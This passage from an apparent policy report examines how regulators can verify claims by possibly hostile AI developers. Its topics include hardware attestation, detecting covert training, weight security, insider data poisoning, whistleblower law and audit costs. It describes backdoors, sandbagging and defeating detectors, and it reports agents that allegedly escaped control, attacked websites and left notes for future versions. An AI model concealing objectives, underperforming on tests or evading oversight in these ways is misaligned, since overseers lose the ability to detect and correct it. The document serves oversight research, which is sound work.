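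Even that may be too much for a large developer. For the cluster of 100,000 chips in the compute accounting example, 5.9% of full capacity over 90 days is about 4.6×10^25 operations, more than four times the EU threshold. The A100 figure may not apply to other chips, but power readings alone cannot fully account for a large cluster's computation.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tests instead whether a sensor can detect a chip doing the wrong kind of work. He clamped a current probe to the supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current during permitted work, which was answering queries and sitting idle. He then set a detector to flag anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, even when he disguised the training in five ways. On a separate test day, it caught all 188 episodes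 of training hidden among ordinary queries, usually within about three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

This is impressive, but he used one chip and a very small model, and did not test a developer that adjusts its disguise to beat the detector. The reference recording is also vulnerable. When he added about 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recording used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed all the training in one of the disguised runs. It still caught undisguised training and raised no false alarms, so a simple test would not have revealed the problem. The verifier therefore needs independent proof of what the chip was doing during the reference recording.

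### What exists so far

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are on sale, and Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has used existing versions in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. In 2026 Nvidia announced a larger system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which VentureBeat describes as the first to extend TEE protection across a whole rack, with 72 AI chips and 36 general-purpose processors. A training run on 100,000 chips would fill nearly 1,400 such racks.

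These products mainly protect customers from their cloud provider. Checking a developer that owns the machines is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) classified 20 mechanisms by readiness. It placed TEE attestation of AI workloads, proof of training and flexHEGs among those that still need research and development.

| Method | State in late 2026 | What the verifier still takes on trust |
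|---|---|---|
| TEE with hardware attestation | On sale | Chipmaker; whoever houses the machine |
| Attestable Audits | Prototype with one small model | Hardware vendor; the test itself |
| Detecting training from supply current | Experiment on one chip | Reference recording; security of the probe |
| Re-running part of a large training run | Proposed for verification, with unsolved spoofing problems | Its own machines; its threshold for a match |
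| Network gateway without shared trusted processors | Design, with a software simulation | Physical security of the whole site; its own hash processor |
| FlexHEG | Design | Enclosure; factories that make the devices |

A buyer can already ask for an attestation that a service runs a particular version of a model, preferably on machines in a third party's data centre. No product yet gives a regulator a complete record of everything a hostile developer's chips have done. An AAL-4 audit, the level meant for hostile developers, would need records of roughly that quality.

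### Why proof of computation is not proof of safety

Even if every part of the verification works and the verifier confirms exactly which data and code produced a model, the training may have been harmful. If the developer planted a concealed objective with examples in that data, re-running the segments will still reproduce the checkpoints, because the developer did train the model that way.

An attested test has a similar limit. The signature can prove that a model got a certain score, but not that the test included the cue that triggers a backdoor. Petrie and colleagues say that making tests reliable is a very difficult open problem when a developer has trained its model to underperform on them. FlexHEGs might help show that no such training took place, but this is hard without exposing the developer's secrets.

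The rule may also be the wrong one. Baker and colleagues point out that a limit on training operations or a required test score may not capture what the regulator wants, such as a model that cannot help someone build a weapon. Hardware can prove that a developer stayed below the limit, but the regulator has to justify the limit with other evidence.

Authentic records would still help an examiner search the training data for a concealed objective. If the hardware fixed the data's hashes during training, a developer could not later remove the planted examples from the examiner's copy without causing a mismatch. Even with the right data, finding a few dozen planted examples among trillions of words would remain difficult.

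## Protecting model weights from thieves and insiders

Weight security is meant to stop thieves and does not restrain a developer that already holds the weights. It does protect against one kind of hostile developer, because a thief who runs a stolen model becomes its new developer and can ignore every promise the original company made. If the original developer is hostile, strong security mainly makes its model harder for outsiders to examine.

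Stealing a model's weights saves the thief the large cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

### Five levels of attacker

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and defined five security levels (SLs) based on the kind of attacker each should withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

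| Level | Attacker | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Multifactor login; access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own staff | Approval by several people; software that makes weights hard to copy |
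| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; vetting of investors |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access |

A company can't make up for weak security in one place by spending more in another. If it guards its main servers perfectly but an engineer keeps a spare copy of the weights somewhere less secure, a thief will take that copy.

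The experts mostly agreed on the first two levels but disagreed deeply about the top two. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written with AI developers and government partners, sets out what a company would need to do to reach that level, and says that some of its requirements depart significantly from current practice.

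The leading developers appear to be well short of that. On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the report relied on two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify it. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), Anthropic responded that defending against state-backed attackers needs more investment, and OpenAI said it uses multiple layers of protection. In ProtoThema's account, neither company disputed the rating.

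Whether a company is at security level 3 (SL3) or just below it matters because SL3 is the first level that covers insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a company at SL2. A company can also meet its own standard without reaching SL3. Anthropic's standard, for example, has excluded sophisticated insiders since May 2025.

Even if the weights stay perfectly secret, a rival can still copy much of what a model does. In distillation, the rival sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American agencies accused six Chinese AI firms of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. A rival can also learn how to build a similar model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen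 can give away some of this knowledge.

### Secrecy and integrity

Secrecy means that nobody copies the weights without permission. Integrity means that nobody secretly alters the weights, the training data or the code that trains and runs the model. RAND's security levels measure protection against theft, and its report leaves integrity to future research. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent scale for integrity, so a buyer who knows that a developer has reached SL3 still knows fairly little about whether an employee could tamper with the model.

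Integrity matters most when a developer is honest as a whole but one employee or faction is not. Suppose an engineer secretly adds a few hundred documents to the training data so that the model writes insecure code for one particular customer. No one steals the weights, and the people who write the model card describe the model as accurately as they can. The company's leaders would want to know about the tampering, but because they don't, they will give an auditor honest answers that are wrong.

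The engineer would not need many documents to plant a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne cite an Anthropic experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Outsiders can try this too, by leaving poisoned text on public websites and hoping a developer collects it. An insider has better odds because they can study the company's data filters and write documents that get through. They can also target the later stages of training, where the data probably gets less scrutiny.

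### Controls on a disloyal employee

The simplest control is to require two people to approve any change to the training data or any release of a new model. Its value depends on who picks the second person. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 employees can approve changes and two of them are working together. If one can choose the other as reviewer, the rule won't stop them. If the system picks a reviewer at random from the other 49, the chance of getting the accomplice is only about 2%. An honest reviewer can still miss the problem. Banerjee and Aarne describe one kind of poisoned data that got past an AI judge even when researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

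Signed records of changes make it harder to swap one model for another. The developer signs a hash of the approved weights and regularly checks that the model serving customers still matches it. The method works less well during training, because the weights change constantly and there is no fixed version to compare them with. Saving a one-terabyte model after each of 100,000 training steps would take 100,000 terabytes of storage. A signature shows only that the model is the approved one, so it would not reveal that an engineer had poisoned the training data before approval.

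Separating duties limits what any one person knows or controls. Banerjee and Aarne suggest giving different data filters to different teams, so that nobody can easily design a document to pass them all. But this slows the work and gives more power to the few people who understand the whole system. They also suggest planting known bad documents in the data. If the filters let these through, someone may have tampered with the filters.

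Independent logs record who changed what, on storage that nobody can overwrite. Volkswagen's employees deleted thousands of documents when discovery was near, and suspects could tamper with an editable log in the same way. The company can keep the log's contents secret and send an outsider a hash of each entry as it is made. The hashes would expose any later rewriting, but not a change that nobody logged.

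A company's leaders can normally override all these controls, so the controls alone offer little protection if the disloyal faction includes the chief executive. They offer more if someone outside the company runs part of the system, for example by keeping the log hashes or giving the second approval for a release.

### The unauthorised change to Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, provides a small public example. On 14 May 2025 its chatbot Grok began telling users of the social network X about claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to questions about something else. Gizmodo quotes xAI's explanation that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 that morning to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. The modified prompt instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

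According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI said the change had bypassed its review process and promised further checks on its employees. IT-Online reports that xAI also began publishing Grok's prompts so that the public could review every change.

Outsiders could see Grok's strange answers and later read the published prompts, but they could not tell who had made the change, whether a manager had asked for it, or how it had got past review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. A published prompt also does not prove that Grok is using it, although hardware attestation could in principle help.

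xAI's account is plausible, because the change was clumsy and embarrassed the company within hours. But xAI would have had reason to issue the same statement if someone senior had ordered the change. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. If both explanations are true, any steps xAI took after the first incident failed to prevent the second. A regulator can count that failure against xAI's competence without deciding whether to believe its account.

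Grok's case was also easy to notice because the instructions were in plain language and affected public conversations straight away. An employee who put the same preference into the training data, tied to a rare trigger, might have gone undetected for months.

### Letting auditors in

Strong secrecy can keep out people who might discover that the weights have been tampered with. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, though others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Such a cut would reduce the number of people who could steal the weights, but also the number who could notice something wrong with them. Security staff who watch for leaks may also treat a whistleblower as a thief. A developer with something to hide can cite security as a reason to refuse auditors access.

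Developers can usually protect model weights from theft and still give auditors access, because an auditor rarely needs to take a copy away. At SL3, authorised staff already work with the weights through software that makes copying difficult. Auditors could use the same kind of software to run tests, examine the model's internal activity or retrain a copy, all on the developer's machines.

A limit on how fast data can leave those machines would add protection. Suppose the limit is 10,000 bytes a second, roughly 1,500 words of English. An auditor could comfortably export test results and notes, but smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take

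10^12 bytes / 10^4 bytes per second = 10^8 seconds

or more than three years. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, and some thought they would severely harm legitimate use. That objection is strong for a service with millions of customers but much weaker for a room with six auditors in it.

The auditors should also be able to see the access records. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that specialised hardware for guarding weights against theft could also help other parties check a developer's commitments about who can use a model and where. Whistleblowers need permission to tell a suitable outsider what they have seen, but they seldom need to take weights or code with them.

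### Making security rules binding

Most security commitments by AI developers have been voluntary and hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the safety policies of twelve developers and found many promises too vague to verify. A policy that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, three times the median. The newsletter ailabwatch points out that Google DeepMind's policy only recommended the security levels it mentioned, which ranged from roughly SL2 to SL4.

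Another RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), looked at seven American systems for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It then set out four approaches for AI.

| Approach | Which developers it covers | How someone checks | What happens after a failure | Expected security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
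| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | Inspections, audits, government attempts to break in, whistleblower reports | Penalties, suspension of operations | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Those that want to sell to the government | Outside assessor, regular scans for weaknesses | Loss of authorisation | Medium |
| Industry certification | Those that join | Outside assessor, regular scans for weaknesses | Loss of certificate, public notice | Medium to low |
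| Self-regulation with government help | Those that choose to cooperate | No formal system | No formal penalty | Low |

Only the government-enforced approach is designed to work even when a developer misstates its own security, because officials can inspect the site and try to break in. It would also require Congress to pass a new law, and Mitch and colleagues expect it to burden industry the most. In late 2026, US federal practice was closest to self-regulation. A large buyer could still copy the second approach by buying only from developers that have passed an outside assessment.

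Even the strictest approach starts with the developer registering its models and assessing itself. If the developer may be hostile, inspectors also need compute records to look for models it did not register.

### Openly released weights

None of these security rules can keep a model away from a hostile user once its developer has published the weights. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies after that point, and the developer cannot recall them. A regulator worried about misuse therefore has to assess the model before its release, assuming that someone will remove its safeguards. Integrity checks remain useful because a buyer can compare a downloaded copy with the developer's published hash to check that nobody altered it.

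## Employees, inspectors and courts as independent sources

Most evidence about a developer's models comes from or through the developer. The developer can less easily edit an employee's testimony, documents produced under a court order, or the server logs of a company that the models attacked.

Independent evidence matters most when the developer's reports are in doubt. In the example of the 99% refusal rate, a reader who thought there was a 20% chance that the developer would publish a good result whatever the test showed ended up 77% sure that the model was safe. A second good report from the same developer raises this only to 80%, because a dishonest developer would have published both reports anyway. If the second result instead comes from an equally accurate test that reaches the reader by another route, the reader's confidence rises from 77% to 97%. If the chance of dishonesty is 50%,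 the developer's second report raises confidence from 63% to 64%, while the independent test raises it from 63% to 94%.

Outsiders found evidence of this kind after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported in September that independent researchers had traced the agents to text-sharing sites, where the agents had exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on Iowa cancer statistics. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed agents requesting one news address tens of thousands of times. These requests left the agents' queries and one user's access key in a log that anyone could read. OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents targeted other sites, but had published details only of the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers didn't need OpenAI's permission to investigate, but they could see only what the agents had left in public.

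### What compulsion adds

If a developer refuses an auditor's request, the auditor can only report the refusal. An official can issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testify, and take a refusal to a judge. The developer may argue that the request is too broad or covers privileged legal advice. If it loses and still refuses, the judge can punish it for contempt of court. Lying under oath is a crime, and destroying documents to obstruct an investigation is also a crime in many circumstances.

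Investigators need documents to still exist when they ask for them. Volkswagen employees deleted thousands of documents before the company admitted cheating. After the July attack, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*, a group of Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. Their demand covered internal messages about the attack, earlier break-ins and any case in which a model had left notes for future versions of itself. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, a developer that blacks out part of a safety document it is required to publish must keep the full version for five years.

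A subpoena is of limited use to an official who doesn't know what to ask for. Regulators had been questioning Volkswagen for more than a year before an employee told them how the cars behaved on test rollers.

### Legal protection for whistleblowers

In 2024 an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that the law had offered him little protection. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report a crime or a breach of regulations, but the dangers that worried him and his colleagues were not illegal.

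SB 53 partly fills this gap. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, shows that a developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists but does not have to prove it. If the employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

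However, the law covers few people. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who happens to discover a hidden training run may not qualify. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, argues that this threshold is too high and that the law leaves out contractors, consultants and outside auditors. She also finds it unclear whether a dismissed employee could recover lost pay.

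Her objection to the threshold is strong when a danger breaks no law, but weaker when a developer lies about catastrophic risk. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about such risk, and a covered employee can report a violation without showing that anyone might die. Other employees can report it under California's older whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

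| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Whom it protects | What they may report | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force in California | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of the law's rules for developers | Most other staff and all contractors; reports to auditors or the press |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending in Congress | Current and former employees; contractors | Security weaknesses; breaches of federal law; failure to respond to a danger | Not yet law |
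| EU Whistleblower Directive | Covers breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026 | Current and former staff; contractors; job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | Dangers that break no rule; hard to use for staff in America |

The federal bill would remove several of SB 53's limits. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. Grassley's was probably one of them.

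The EU's whistleblower directive requires employers to justify any punishment that follows a protected report. It also protects some public disclosures, such as those made after the authorities have failed to act. Because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, an employee can often describe a danger as a breach of the law. The European Commission has run an anonymous reporting channel for such breaches since November 2025. But an engineer in San Francisco who loses their job after using the channel may struggle to enforce a European right against an American employer.

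### The three researchers dismissed by OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff had asked them a week earlier to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Balesni says investigators identified that researcher as Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help investigate the Hugging Face attack and has since hired him.

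OpenAI says its investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it added that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in their open letter, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company gave no further details.

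All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he writes that the company told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, and gave him nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Both men say OpenAI also cited their use of disappearing messages on Signal, a private messaging app. OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved Signal, but that the use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals.

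The company gave Wang a different reason. She says it accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She also says that she had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. A developer has good reason to protect its designs and may not be able to describe a leak without repeating it. But OpenAI has published no evidence, and some of the messages that might have settled the dispute have disappeared.

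Even if the researchers' account is accurate, SB 53 may not help them much. It protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority and certain people inside the company, but METR and Greenblatt are none of these. The three would have a better case if they could show that they were dismissed partly for warning their own managers about a danger or breach that the law covers. A legislature could close the gap by also protecting reports to accredited auditors.

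Clear company rules on what employees can share would also help. The Journal reports that Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR except in listed categories, such as model designs. Employees can follow that rule, and outsiders can see what it excludes.

Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear is plausible whoever is right about the dismissals, because nobody outside the investigation knows exactly what the three did wrong. As an invented example, suppose that 50 people know about a serious problem and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one reports it is about 64%. If fear halves each person's chance, that falls to about 39%. If only five people know, it is under 10% even without the fear. In practice, colleagues who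 watch the same dismissals will not decide independently.

A hostile developer can hide its wrongdoing from most of its employees. Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a salesman for Crypto AG, in 1992 and held him for about nine months. He could not tell his interrogators that the company had rigged its machines, because he did not know. Employees who do speak can be mistaken or have a grudge. A regulator should treat a tip as a reason to demand particular records, and base its decision on those records.

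### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models. OpenAI replied that it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Bonta sued the company on 16 November.

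The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* presents his allegations "based on information and belief", and no court has yet decided whether they are true.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about its safety precautions. The company had assured them that it tested experimental models in secure environments under constant oversight. He claims that it broke its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. In the weeks before the July attack, it allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers.

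He also claims that the July attack was one of many incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The agents' alleged targets include foreign government databases of sensitive health information and OpenAI's own systems, where they allegedly obtained administrator access. The figure may be the most informative part of the complaint, because it is unflattering to OpenAI and the company reportedly gave it to an official with legal powers. But it does not show how serious most of the incidents were, or what the company counted as losing control.

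Bonta's complaint about the subpoenas bears most directly on OpenAI's candour. He alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and instead sent public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of repeated obstruction. If Bonta is right, OpenAI has been selective in what it tells a regulator as well as the public. But the company might have been disputing the scope of the request in good faith, or still collecting the records.

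OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the company's technical reports, independent reviews and stronger safeguards, and said it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). His point about other laboratories has some merit, since Anthropic and Google also disclosed break-ins, but it does not address the claims that OpenAI made misleading statements and withheld details.

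Bonta bases the suit on California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53 and have no threshold of 50 casualties. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or injury, though an incident can also qualify under another part of the definition, such as when a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Many of the alleged incidents may therefore never have been reportable.

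The suit gives the state more ways to get evidence. The state's lawyers can request internal documents and question employees under oath, and a judge can rule on OpenAI's objections. This takes time, and the July attack is long over, but a court can still prevent later harm by ordering a company to change its conduct, as Bonta has requested. Florida has gone further and asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

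### What the European Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can require a developer to hand over documents, including its safety test results. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then give access to the model through its ordinary interface or by other technical means, which can include the source code.

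The Commission can then request that the developer fix a problem, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer up to the same limit for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so it can punish a false answer without proving that the model was dangerous.

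These powers work best on models sold in Europe. The Act's articles on general-purpose models allow examination of the model but do not mention searching the company's offices. They may not cover an experimental model that a developer uses only internally. By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have announced a fine or a compulsory evaluation under these powers, but four months is a short time for an investigation, so this is little evidence of how strict the Commission will be.

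### Developers that penalties do not deter

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum European fine is €600 million. If the company could gain €100 million by hiding a failed test, the fine would deter it only if the chance of paying it in full exceeded one in six. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, for companies with revenue above $500 million, so even a certain penalty for one violation would not deter a company with that much to gain.

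Fines may not stop a hostile developer, so officials have to find out in time to block a release. But blocking it does not help if the developer itself intends to use the model.

Independent scrutiny can be even harder when a developer works for a government. SB 53 excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. It may therefore not protect an employee who fears what a model might do in lawful military use.

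A foreign state can refuse inspectors entry and protect its laboratory from foreign courts. The Commission could keep the laboratory's model off the European market, but that would not hurt a military laboratory that sells nothing abroad. Other governments would have to get their evidence about such a laboratory from their intelligence agencies, defectors and records of who bought the chips.

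## What it costs to presume the developer hostile

Evidence outside a developer's control costs more to get than evidence the developer hands over. A regulator that presumes developers are hostile imposes that extra cost on every developer it covers. If few developers are hostile, as seems likely, honest ones bear most of the cost.

### Audit prices

Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit, in which the auditor takes company statements largely on trust, would cost $300,000 to $600,000. AAL-2 would cost $1 million or more, and the two levels that look for deliberate deception would cost several million dollars a year. They say all these figures are very uncertain.

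The table compares the estimates with $200 million, roughly the reported cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra, and with the $5 million annual budget of a hypothetical small developer. For the top levels, the table uses $5 million for "several million."

| Audit | Estimated price | Share of a $200 million training run | Share of a $5 million annual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000–600,000 | 0.15–0.3% | 6–12% |
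| AAL-2 | $1 million or more | 0.5% or more | 20% or more |
| AAL-3 or AAL-4 | $5 million a year | 2.5% | 100% |

A leading developer can afford any of these audits. The small developer could just about pay for an AAL-1 audit, but a top-level audit would use up its whole budget.

Whether an expensive audit is worth the money depends on how likely concealment is. Suppose a $5 million audit catches a concealed problem 70% of the time, early enough to prevent the harm. If there is a 10% chance that the developer is concealing something, the audit pays for itself when the harm would exceed

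$5 million / (0.1 × 0.7) ≈ $71 million

At a 1% chance of concealment, the figure rises to about $714 million, still less than the $1 billion in damage that counts as catastrophic under California's SB 53. An expensive audit can therefore make sense even for a developer with a good record, if its models could do damage on that scale.

False alarms add a cost beyond the auditor's fee. Suppose 90% of developers are honest, 5% of the honest ones fail the audit by mistake, and each mistaken failure delays a product at a cost of $100 million. False alarms then cost an average of 0.9 × 0.05 × $100 million, or $4.5 million, per audit, almost as much as the audit itself. A quick second check before anyone halts a release would avoid much of this cost.

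Some checks that presume dishonesty are fairly cheap. IAPS estimates that several years of software location checks on exported chips would cost less than one AAL-2 audit. Hoefer objects that law-abiding companies would bear the burden of installing unproven systems and dealing with false alarms, while smugglers carried on through shell companies. His objection has some force, but most kinds of inspection also burden businesses that follow the rules.

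### Slower chips and slower staff

Trusted execution environments (TEEs), which shield a program from the machine's operator, slow down AI workloads. On a general-purpose processor, using a TEE in Schnabl and colleagues' audit prototype more than doubled the price of running the model, from $2.61 to $5.80 per 100,000 tokens.

The overhead is much smaller on recent AI chips. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same server with the protection on and off. The protection slowed responses to queries by only 1–3% with good settings, but by 30–40% with poor ones.

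The calculations ran at almost full speed. Most of the delay came from encrypting the commands that the main processor sends to each AI chip and the data that the chips exchange. Each command took about 12 microseconds longer. A test program that sent 181 commands for every step of an answer ran 2.4 times slower, but when the researchers bundled the commands into one, it ran 4% slower. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, which appears to have a commercial interest in low figures.

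Tests on Nvidia's older H100 chip gave less favourable results. Chrapek (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a loss of 4–8%, which shrank when the chip handled more queries at once. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found that output fell by about 15% for a small model and 17% for a larger one. They report these drops as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the slower speed. The researchers, who work at Mozilla, suggest that operators start by reserving 15–25% more capacity.

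Protected training costs more than protected answering. Asad and Grunseid put the loss at 10–13% on eight chips, all of it from encrypted traffic between them. If chip time made up the whole cost of a $200 million training run, the developer would spend roughly $20 million to $30 million more to finish it. That is at least four times the assumed price of a top-level audit. The figure could be higher, because large runs use many servers and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers. Repeating a 3% sample of the training to check the developer's records would add about $6 million.

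There are reasons to pay for this protection besides distrust of the developer. Chrapek proposes it for fields such as healthcare and finance, where customers need to keep their data confidential. A developer that buys protected chips for those customers can also use them for verification, so a regulator should count only the additional expense.

Tight security also slows people down. For example, if extra approvals and isolated machines take half an hour out of an eight-hour day for each of 500 researchers, the developer loses the equivalent of about 31 researchers. Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict security rules could limit innovation and harm American competitiveness. They propose proportionate requirements, based on the risk a company poses and what it can manage.

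### More people who could leak the model

Every auditor with access to a developer's weights or training methods is another person a spy could bribe or hack. Brundage and colleagues list leaks, theft and sabotage among the dangers of deep access. Privacy rules also limit who can read some datasets, and export controls may restrict what foreign nationals can see.

The added risk depends on how many people already have access. Six auditors increase a group of 200 by 3% but a group of 20 by 30%. Auditors would therefore add proportionally more risk at a developer that has reduced access to the low tens for security reasons, and an AAL-4 audit would bring in several teams of them.

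Other industries handle this problem routinely. When one company considers buying another, it may appoint a "clean team", whose members can read the target's secrets but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. AI auditors can divide the work so that nobody sees everything. They can also work on monitored devices, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, but a developer that monitors the devices can watch the audit, so if the developer may be hostile, someone else should supply and monitor them.

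### Willing companies that start to resist

In *Going by the Book* (1982), Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan argued that rigid enforcement can make cooperative companies uncooperative. Legislators write detailed rules with the worst companies in mind, and inspectors apply them to the letter to every company. A well-run company has to pay for measures that don't make it any safer, and the inspector won't listen to its objections. Its managers come to see the inspector as an opponent. They do only what the rules require, refer questions to lawyers, and stop volunteering information about problems the rules don't mention.

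That last reaction would be harmful in AI, where developers have found serious incidents by searching their own records. But Bardach and Kagan also understood why legislators prefer strict rules. Inspectors with a lot of discretion can become too friendly with the companies they inspect.

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested a simple version of the idea in the laboratory. One player, the agent, received 120 units of money and decided how many to give to a second player, the principal, who received two units for each unit given. Before the agent decided, the principal could set a minimum gift or let the agent give any amount. A purely selfish agent would give nothing when free to choose and exactly the minimum when one was set, so a principal who expected selfishness would always set a minimum.

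The principals who imposed a minimum often lost money. When the minimum was 5 units, agents gave about 25 on average if left free but only about 12 if controlled. With a minimum of 10, they gave 23 if free and 17.5 if controlled. A minimum of 20 made little difference, with agents giving about 27 if free and 25 if controlled. Most agents who reacted badly said they took the control as a sign of distrust. This is awkward for regulators, because weak control seems to cause resentment without forcing people to do much.

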